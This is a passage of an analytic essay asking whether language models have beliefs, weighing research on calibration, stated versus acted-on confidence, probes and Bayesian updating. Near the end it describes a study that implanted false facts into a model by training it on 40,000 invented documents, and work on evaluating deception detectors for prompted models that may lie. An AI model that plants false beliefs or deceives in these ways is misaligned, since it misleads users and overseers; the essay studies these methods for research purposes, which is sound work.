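The results on model size make it harder to treat calibration as evidence of belief. Models with less than a billion parameters were very well calibrated, and more capable models were no better. If calibration were a good sign of belief, we would have about as much reason to attribute beliefs to the smallest model as to one more than a hundred times larger.

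### What later training does to calibration

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more useful, and this often makes it overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model. The pretrained version and one trained further on example answers, with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had additional training to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was significantly miscalibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces charts of GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers, and describes the earlier version as well calibrated.

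Rewards can be expected to have this effect, because rewarding only correct answers pushes the probability of a model's favourite answer towards 1, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked very poorly calibrated, and that raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. Changing that setting is unlikely to have given the model beliefs.

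Developers can also reward calibration directly. *CALIBER* (2026) compares several methods, including RLVR, which rewards only correct answers, and RLCR, which also rewards a model for stating a confidence close to the outcome. *RL-ARC* (2026) tests both, together with a new method of its own, on a model with 8 billion parameters. These are the results for SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

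| Training | Share correct | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| RLVR | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| RLCR | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| RL-ARC | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The model got about a tenth of the questions right under every method, while its expected calibration error ranged from 0.84 down to 0.28. Most of this improvement could come from stating lower confidence, since a model that gave 10 percent confidence every time would have a calibration error of about 0. The rise in AUROC is more interesting because it means the model became somewhat better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. But we can't tell from the scores whether it learned to report doubts it already had or learned which questions tend to go with low numbers.

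Rewarding calibration doesn't always produce finely graded confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that stated confidence bunches at a few high values after reinforcement learning. Adding a training stage before reinforcement learning reduced the bunching. With one method, it also raised the rank correlation between average confidence and accuracy across sets of mathematics problems from 0.619 to 0.976.

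### How well calibrated are recent models?

Developers seldom publish calibration results for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of what we know about calibration comes from outside researchers.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Picking one of the four options at random and always saying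 "25 percent" would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

Calibration can differ a lot between models from different companies. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 percent confidence in nearly all its answers but was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the test buried the relevant evidence.

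Harder problems produced a much larger gap. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures from geometric analysis. They had the model choose 100 that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability of success and then tried to solve them. The researchers removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, which left 87.

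| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The gaps in the five rows are 0.477, 0.568, 0.548, 0.450 and 0.900. Weighting each gap by the number of conjectures in its row gives an ECE of 0.513. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 conjectures, but it solved 9. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every conjecture a 50 percent chance. But it was fairly good at ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75 percent or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence, because a list of conjectures that look easy will tend to include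 those whose difficulty it underestimated.

A model can also be well calibrated on each kind of question while giving inconsistent answers to related questions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to output calibrated probabilities instead of text. For each of 160 items, exactly one of three labels was correct, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. When Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Someone who bet on all three labels at prices adding up to 1.14 would be certain to lose money, as Ana would if she bought both of her 60-cent tickets. People's credences are often incoherent too, so this doesn't show that Jev has no credences. But a calibration test wouldn't have revealed the incoherence.

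### The best case for belief

Someone who thinks calibration is evidence of belief need not be persuaded by the card. Suppose a model is well calibrated about chemistry, cricket and contract law, although nobody trained it to state its confidence on those subjects. It looks things up, hedges or declines to answer when its confidence is low, and answers directly when its confidence is high. Perhaps the best explanation is that it has internal states that track how reliable it is on each subject, and that these states do much of what credences do in people. Keeling and Street (2024) considered this kind of argument promising but inconclusive.

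This argument is much better than one from calibration alone, but most of its strength comes from other evidence. Calibration is only the match between the model's numbers and its success rate. The jump from 18 to 78 percent after the rodeo article shows sensitivity to evidence, which a badly calibrated model could also have. Looking things up, hedging and declining to answer are ways of using confidence. Two models could have identical calibration scores even if one looks things up whenever its confidence is below 60 percent and the other does so at random. Only the first gives us reason to think that whatever lies behind the number affects what the model does.

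We also need to know why a model declines to answer or hedges. Many of the refusals that ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded came when they asked for a particular word from a well-known book, and most of those were about copyright, not doubt. A model may also answer when it is unsure. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so training to do well on them encourages guessing. These behaviours would be better evidence of belief if they changed together, so that an article that raised the model's confidence also stopped it hedging and searching.

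Even a system that did all this might have a weak claim to be a believer. Suppose a phone's map shows its position inside a circle, which grows when the satellite signal is poor. The phone is inside the circle 95 percent of the time in cities where its designers never tested it. When the circle gets too big, the phone searches for nearby wireless networks to find its position more precisely. It tracks its own reliability, shows its uncertainty and gathers information when it needs to. Dennett might call it a "sorta" believer, and most people wouldn't go even that far, because its internal states bear on one question and guide very few actions. A language model has a far wider range of behaviour, but measuring how well calibrated its internal states are doesn't show how much of that behaviour they guide. Finding that out takes different experiments.

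### "It is calibrated, so it believes"

Kadavath and colleagues come close to this inference. They write that if a model judges answers better than chance, and especially if it is calibrated, its probability for "True" "indicates whether the model believes a response is valid". The barometer screen also does better than chance and is perfectly calibrated, but its "60 percent" doesn't indicate that it believes anything about rain. The inference needs the further premise that the probability comes from a state of the model that works as a belief. Given that premise, we can use calibration to judge how far to trust the model's opinions. They may have meant "believes" only as shorthand, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from "what humans say".

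ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that the expected Brier score is lowest when a model "reports its true belief". The mathematics behind this doesn't require any beliefs. If the chance of rain is 0.3, a forecast of q has an expected score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest when q is 0.3. This is true whether q comes from a person or a card. For someone who has a credence of 0.3, the rule is a good reason to report it honestly, because any other number would have a worse expected score by her own lights. The card does equally well with no belief to report. They also recognise that the numbers models state may partly reflect how they follow instructions, or how somebody worded the prompt.

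### "It is overconfident, so it doesn't really believe"

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 on questions about causes and on whether arguments were logically valid. On the logic questions, both OpenAI models gave every answer a confidence score of 100, although no model got more than about 70 percent right at the first attempt. Pawitan and Holmes concluded from this overconfidence and the effects of rewording their prompts that the models "do not have any internally coherent sense of confidence".

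Overconfidence isn't evidence that a model lacks beliefs. Petra is 20 percentage points overconfident about the weather, and a mathematician who expected to settle 54 conjectures and settled 9 would be far more overconfident, but both have plenty of beliefs. If "overconfident" is meant literally, an overconfident model has some confidence, so its overconfidence can't be evidence that it has none. If the word only means that the model's numbers are higher than its success rate, it applies equally to a card reading "90 percent" in a town where it seldom rains, and so isn't evidence for or against belief.

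The effects of rewording are more relevant. When Pawitan and Holmes told Mistral to think again carefully about the questions on causes, it kept only 13 percent of its answers. When they first asked it for a confidence score, and then explained that they always ask models to double-check, it kept 98 percent. A swing this large makes it hard to credit the model with one stable level of confidence, as was the case with Geraldine. But Pawitan and Holmes treat keeping an answer as a sign of high confidence, and it may be closer to a measure of firmness. They also point out that telling a model to think again can suggest its answer was wrong.

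Their least charitable interpretation is that the models don't recognize at all whether their answers are true. Some of their own results count against this. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o was right 80 percent of the time when it gave a score of 95 or more, and 60 percent of the time when it gave a lower score. Its scores therefore carried some information about which answers were right, as the barometer screen's do about rain.

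## Can we measure whether a model has beliefs separately from how confident it is?

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, set out to investigate whether language models believe their own answers, but they measured confidence. GPT-4o's average stated confidence in its answers to science questions was 0.925 with no evidence, 0.986 after a passage supporting the right answer and 0.861 after an irrelevant passage. Its stated confidence responded to what it had read, but that doesn't show it had beliefs, since the barometer screen's forecasts also respond to the weather. Because Kim and colleagues took belief to be a probability, as Bayesian theories do, their experiment could not have found a model that was confident but had no beliefs. *BASIL* (2025) is more careful, defining a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it states and making no assumption about what is going on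 inside.

We would learn more by checking whether a single state underlies many different answers and decisions. Smolin and Wilder designed an experiment to check this. It gives one number for how confident a model is and another for how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the medical cases, the model read details such as a patient's age, weight and medical history, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second subject was Werewolf, a party game in which most of the players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model read the transcript of a game and judged whether a particular player was one. The third subject was social science survey experiments. The model read about two versions of an experiment and judged whether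 the first would produce a higher average result than the second.

They asked 16 questions about each case. One asked for a probability, and two asked for the same judgement in other forms, such as a choice between "very unlikely" and "very likely" with three options in between. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were also decisions, but they came with instructions about how to weigh the risks. For example:

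- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

These are the same decision for anyone who only wants the best average result. At a probability of 20 percent, the bet's expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so it is worth accepting only when the probability is higher. Each kind of instruction also had versions equivalent to thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent.

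### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single hidden number, z, lay behind all 16 of a model's answers about a case. It is between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, or that the player is a werewolf. The probability the model states should equal z on average, with some random variation. For each yes-or-no decision, they used this formula:

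logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

Here logit(x) means ln(x/(1 − x)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The value of α determines how readily the model answers "yes" to that question, and β, which must be positive, determines how sharply its decisions depend on z. If α is 2.2 and β is 2 for the plain screening question, the model will recommend screening about 10 percent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.25, and about 90 percent of the time when z is 0.5. With a much larger β, and α adjusted to match, it would almost never recommend screening just below 0.25 and almost always just above it. The strongest models' decisions came closest to a sharp threshold like this.

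They estimated α and β for each question from some of the cases. In about 100 other cases per subject, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict answers they had held back. For instance, they predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability judgements, and then the three judgements from the 13 decisions.

For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5). They also accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers (R-squared). Weaker models scored much lower on both measures. The strongest models remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted a version of the formula to two subjects and two kinds of instruction, then tested it on the remaining subject and kind. Adding a second hidden number, or letting the formula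 take more flexible shapes, didn't improve the predictions.

A single stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined. In the best models, it recovered over 90 percent of their predictive performance above chance. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86.

Weaker models often made different decisions when equivalent instructions were worded differently. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold, although Smolin and Wilder point out that caution about risk could explain this. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model they examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra.

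### What each number measures

If z is a model's credence, then on a view like Dennett's, the accuracy of the predictions is evidence of a different quantity, the degree to which the model is a believer. Smolin and Wilder don't stress this difference, but it is easy to see in a single case.

Suppose a model's z for a patient is 0.5. All 12 decisions with instructions have thresholds below 50 percent, so the model should answer "yes" to every one. If it does and also states a probability of 50 percent, the formula fits its answers extremely well, although the model is completely undecided about whether the patient is ill. Suppose another model states 95 percent, declines the bet that gains 19 points, accepts the one that gains 2, and screens at a threshold of 20 percent but not at 5. Its stated confidence is much higher than the first model's, but no value of z fits its answers well.

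As with the ten tickets on rain, the score for fit isn't the percentage to which the model is a believer. The score could change with different questions or patients even if the model stayed the same.

Fit isn't completely independent of credence either, because the scores depend on how much z varies from case to case. A perfectly consistent model that knew nothing about kidneys might have a credence of 0.5 about every patient. Its stated probabilities would differ only by chance, so nobody could predict which patients would get the higher ones, and its R-squared would be about zero, like that of a model that answered at random. So before concluding from a low score that a model has no beliefs about a subject, we should check whether it has the same credence in every case.

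### When words and actions come apart

Wilder also worked on an earlier study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which compared what models state with what they do. The researchers gave four models descriptions of patients in four medical tasks. They asked for a probability of illness in one conversation and a diagnosis in another, which the model could decline to make.

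If a model bases its diagnosis on its stated probability, that probability should reflect everything the model has inferred about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30 percent probability of being ill, and diagnoses forty of them as ill. If those forty are ill more often than the other sixty, the model's diagnoses used information that its stated probabilities left out.

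Yamin and colleagues found extra information of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability improved their statistical predictions of who was ill by about 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout. The average improvement was only 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and for two of those three models it could have been due to chance.

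Passing this test wouldn't show that a model has beliefs. A machine that stated random probabilities and made random diagnoses would pass, because its decisions would contain no information about anyone's health. Yamin and colleagues therefore also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly shifted the wrong way in only one, Llama on children with fever. Yamin and colleagues describe passing both tests as "closer to failing to falsify" a model's report of its belief than to proving it, and a sophisticated enough liar could also pass both.

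Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger gaps. They asked seven models how confident they were about future events, then had them bet on those events at market odds. Nearly all the models bet on the right side when the market gave a fair coin a 25 or 75 percent chance of landing heads, so they could handle the task in principle. But on real forecasting questions, no model took the side favoured by its own confidence in more than 79 percent of its bets, and the GPT models often took the opposite side.

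Sensible learning from the market can explain the models' timid bets but not many of their reversed ones. Suppose a model's credence is 0.3 and the market's price implies 0.6. Learning from the market might raise the model's credence to 0.5, but that is still below 0.6, so it should still bet that the event won't happen. It should switch sides only if its credence rises above 0.6.

The models' bets were nevertheless consistent. When Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about how to value money, the directions of a model's old and new bets had a correlation of about 90 percent. This correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish between two explanations. The model might have had stable credences that the questions about confidence failed to measure, or it might have been following a simple rule, such as always backing the market's favourite, which would produce consistent bets without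 any opinion about the events.

In another test, models could look up the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. Most models were somewhat more likely to search when their confidence was low, but in a few cases confidence and searching were almost unrelated. Across all the tests, the correlation between how well a model's actions matched its confidence and how well calibrated it was averaged only 0.17. This supports the suspicion that we can learn little from a model's calibration about how much its confidence guides what it does.

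Models also tend to answer when they would do better to decline. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that is 70 percent confident can expect to lose 2 points by answering, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly kept answering when the penalties were high, although their stated confidence was informative enough to guide better decisions. Training that rewards guessing could produce this habit even in a model with real credences, much as a shop assistant trained never to say "I don't know" might give customers answers she doubts.

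Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. In the four models he tested, stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model gave its answer than to whether the answer was right. For Ramsey, a degree of belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on the belief, so a number that predicts what a model will do has one feature of a degree of belief, even when it is a poor guide to which answers to trust.

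These results may differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because the two studies tested different models. Pal and colleagues' models included Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which are much less capable than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder also found their weaker models hard to predict. The methods differ too. Pal and colleagues assume that a model should maximise its expected winnings, calculated from its stated confidence, whereas Smolin and Wilder let each decision have its own threshold and only require that a higher z make "yes" more likely.

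### "Its answers are inconsistent, so it isn't confident"

Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for three labels added up to more than 1. They also asked separately whether each label was correct and whether it was not correct, two probabilities that should add up to 1. They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, measuring Qwen's confidence both by its token probabilities and by asking it to state a probability.

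| System | Average distance of the total from 1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 32 of 480 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 200 of 480 |
| Qwen, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 57 of 480 |

In 196 of those 200 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" both to a statement and to its negation. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 for the statement and 0.10 for the negation. Its first answer implies a credence of 0.05 in the statement, and its second implies 0.90. Both answers are firm, whereas a model that was unsure would have given "yes" a probability of about 0.5 each time. Averaging the two credences gives 0.475, which would wrongly suggest that the model is unsure.

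We can infer low confidence from inconsistency only if we also assume that the model has one middling credence and that its answers vary because of it. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. If we ask exactly the same question a hundred times at temperature 1 and get "yes" fifty times, a credence of 0.5 might explain the answers. The assumption is much less reasonable when the answers change with the wording. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's token probabilities were no more coherent where they indicated more confidence, so doubt doesn't seem to have caused the incoherence. Jev's inconsistencies, however, were concentrated in cases where it was uncertain. We therefore have to check for each system whether inconsistency is a sign of doubt.

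Bets can also distinguish the two explanations. A model with a settled credence of 0.475 should accept a bet that gains 2 points if the statement is true and loses 1 if it is false, however we word the bet. An inconsistent model might accept it in one wording and refuse it in another. Averaging the model's responses across wordings would hide this inconsistency, as with Geraldine.

We also can't conclude that a model has no beliefs just because it is inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder point out that people show all the same kinds of incoherence. The amount of incoherence matters, though, and it varies widely between models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

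A model's probabilities can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose it gives a patient a 20 percent chance of having a disease, then learns of a symptom that it considers three times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't. By Bayes' rule, its new probability should be (0.2 × 3)/(0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or about 43 percent. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models departed from this rule using several ways of updating on evidence. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that the models' probabilistic picture of the world was wrong to begin with. If the 20 percent or the "three times as likely" is badly wrong, applying Bayes' rule correctly can still give a poor estimate.

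This counts against treating a model as a perfect reasoner, but it isn't much evidence about whether the model has beliefs, since few people would get 43 percent either. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed the rule more closely. That fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models are easier to predict by attributing beliefs to them.

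### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Behaviour is indirect evidence of what a model represents, so some researchers train probes on its internal activity instead. A common kind of probe multiplies each number in a record of that activity by a weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Researchers set the probe's weights by training it on many statements they have already labelled true or false. If a new statement produces a score of 0.85, the probe outputs 0.70. This output estimates how likely the statement is to be true, given the model's activity and the examples the researchers chose. It doesn't show that the model is 70 percent confident in the statement. Another team might train a probe whose scores are all twice as large. For the same activity in the same model, that probe's score would be 1.70 and its output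 about 0.85. The model might also represent the statement as certainly true in a way that the probe detects only weakly.

Yamin and colleagues raise the related worry that the labels bring in information from outside the model. A probe that learns which patterns of activity go with true statements may pick up something that helps predict the truth but that the model never uses as a belief.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's four standards, mentioned earlier, help with this problem. An internal state is a better candidate for a belief if it is accurate about things the model has had a chance to learn, is coherent (it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true, for example), works the same way across different subjects, and is used by the model in producing its output. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and none of them requires high confidence.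 A state that gave 0.5 to the statement that an unseen coin landed heads, gave 0.5 to its negation, and led the model to bet accordingly would meet the standards of coherence and use.

Beliefs can be false, so accuracy is more useful for finding the right internal state than for testing whether each thing that state represents is a belief. Petra, for example, was wrong about the weather on 30 percent of days and still had beliefs about it every morning.

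Use is the standard a probe is least able to check by itself. Mendozza and Søgaard could check it because they also altered the models' activity. To treat a probe's output as a credence, we would also want to know that small changes in the activity produce matching changes in the model's bets and stated probabilities. Otherwise, we know only that the model uses what the probe found, not what credence it represents.

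Researchers can also mistake their own uncertainty for the model's confidence. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tries to distinguish well-connected beliefs from isolated ones by checking whether a model that gets a fact right also gets neighbouring facts right. If it names the director of *Fight Club*, for example, we could ask who starred in the film and when it came out. The method's formula gives the probability that the model's belief is "structured", given all its answers. That probability is an observer's credence about the model's state. It could be 0.9 for a model that was only 60 percent confident of the director.

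### How deeply does a model believe an implanted fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach and tried to give models new, false beliefs, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used three methods on Llama 3.3 70B: stating the false claim in the prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with it, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that took the claim for granted.

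They then measured "belief depth", which covers how widely a model applies a fact, how well the fact holds up when challenged, and whether the model represents it internally the way it represents other things it has learned. To test how widely the model applied the cake fact, they asked it for smart oven code, bakery safety procedures, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. To challenge the fact, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

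Models that got the fact from a prompt used it in their work but often gave it up under pressure. Editing the network generally failed to make models apply the fact elsewhere. Training on the documents worked best, and models usually kept the facts implanted this way through both the warning and the debate, unless the facts contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

One of the exceptions resembles the human cases of in-between believing. A model trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it actually weakens with the square) used the cube law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text asserting the cube law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false. As with Ellen and her Spanish nouns, whether we say the model believes the law depends on which of its answers we want to predict.

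Belief depth mainly measures how far a model counts as believing a particular thing, which differs both from its credence and from the degree to which the model is a believer at all. If 60 percent of a model's answers about baking fit the false temperature of 450°F, its credence in that temperature isn't necessarily 0.6. It might be certain of 450°F when it writes code and certain of 350°F when it writes recipes. A model could also deeply believe that something is uncertain. If the documents had described a coin that lands heads half the time, the model might apply that fact everywhere and defend it in every debate, while having a credence of 0.5 that the next toss would land heads.

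The probes in this study show how hard it is to interpret internal evidence. Ordinary probes, trained on 200 quiz questions, mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, looking for any direction in its activity that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones. Even when a probe detected a false fact, the model may still have believed it. For example, the invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe could have detected traces of that instead.

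The comparison also can't settle whether a model has beliefs at all. Slocum and colleagues judge an implanted fact by how closely it resembles what the model learned in its original training. If a model believes that Paris is in France, then it probably also believes a deeply implanted fact about cakes. But someone who doubts that the model believes anything about Paris can accept all of their results and have the same doubt about the cakes.

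### Does a model need to understand belief?

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that such a sentence can be true but is absurd to assert, because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The absurdity goes away if someone merely reads the sentence aloud from a worksheet.

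The models mostly got this right. They rated Moore's sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions. Models that reasoned before answering accepted one of Moore's sentences 53 percentage points more often when a character called Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet than when she was asserting it. The same change raised their acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points.

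But the models didn't seem to reach these judgements by reasoning about what Robin believed. Zheng and colleagues described situations and asked what Robin would say in each. They separately asked which situations she might be in if she said one of Moore's sentences. Many models answered that she wouldn't say such a sentence if she had good evidence of rain but believed it was dry. Yet when told that she had said one, the same models answered that she might well be in that situation. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning, which suggests they were recalling a rule about the paradox.

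This is a reason to be cautious when a model says "I believe" or "I don't believe", since the model may be applying a rule about how people use those words, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has beliefs. A two-year-old who believes her ball is under the sofa would do far worse on Zheng and colleagues' questions, and a program containing a list of Moore's sentences could do very well on many of them.

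### Is predicting well enough?

A simple program could score very well on Smolin and Wilder's kidney questions. It could calculate each patient's risk from a published formula, output that number when asked for a probability, and compare it with the right threshold for each decision. A single z would predict its answers almost perfectly, but most people wouldn't call it a believer. Someone who thinks, as Hofweber and colleagues do, that beliefs must be states that are defective if false would also want to know what the program's internal states are for.

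Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. But their results are harder to dismiss than the program's would be, because nobody wrote a risk formula for the models to follow, and the same simple pattern fits the models' answers about patients, werewolves and surveys. By Bennett's standard, attributing beliefs is more justified when it unifies behaviour that no single mechanical rule explains. A language model's answers across these subjects are a better candidate for that than the program's.

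Even so, three subjects are not many. Each case had one unknown with two possible answers, and the model made a single decision with no further consequences. Ana's belief that the shop exists, by contrast, makes her get into the car, choose a road and feel annoyed if she finds a car park there instead. Smolin and Wilder think researchers should next look beyond single decisions. One way would be to give a model a project lasting several days and see whether what it learned on Monday explains what it does on Thursday.

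### Which thing has the belief?

When we say "the model" believes something, we might mean the network's weights, which are the same in every conversation. We might instead mean a single conversation, in which the network works from a particular text, or a persona, a character the network plays in many conversations.

To compare the weights with single conversations, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped predict what the model would do after a different piece, but less accurately than they predicted what it would do after the same piece. So a model tends to hold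 similar opinions across conversations, but it can also form opinions specific to one conversation.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* supports this. It found that probabilities from different conversations often broke the laws of probability, while those that stronger models gave within one conversation were mostly coherent. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If each conversation is a separate believer, some of the mismatches they found between words and actions may be disagreements between two believers.

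Whether a model has beliefs also affects whether it is lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt which seems to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. If a model states something in one conversation and denies it in another, it may be lying in one of them or sincerely hold different views in each. When a model is prompted to play a dishonest character, it is also unclear whether the model means to deceive anyone or is just following instructions. Smith and colleagues think such questions may not always have a definite answer for current models.

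Suppose a network reads the transcript of a Werewolf game in ten separate conversations. In five it reasons its way to a probability of 0.2 that Jamie is a werewolf, and in the other five to 0.8. It votes and bets accordingly in each. If each conversation is a believer, there are ten believers, all fairly confident. If the weights are the only believer, giving them the average credence of 0.5 would predict the bets badly in all ten conversations.
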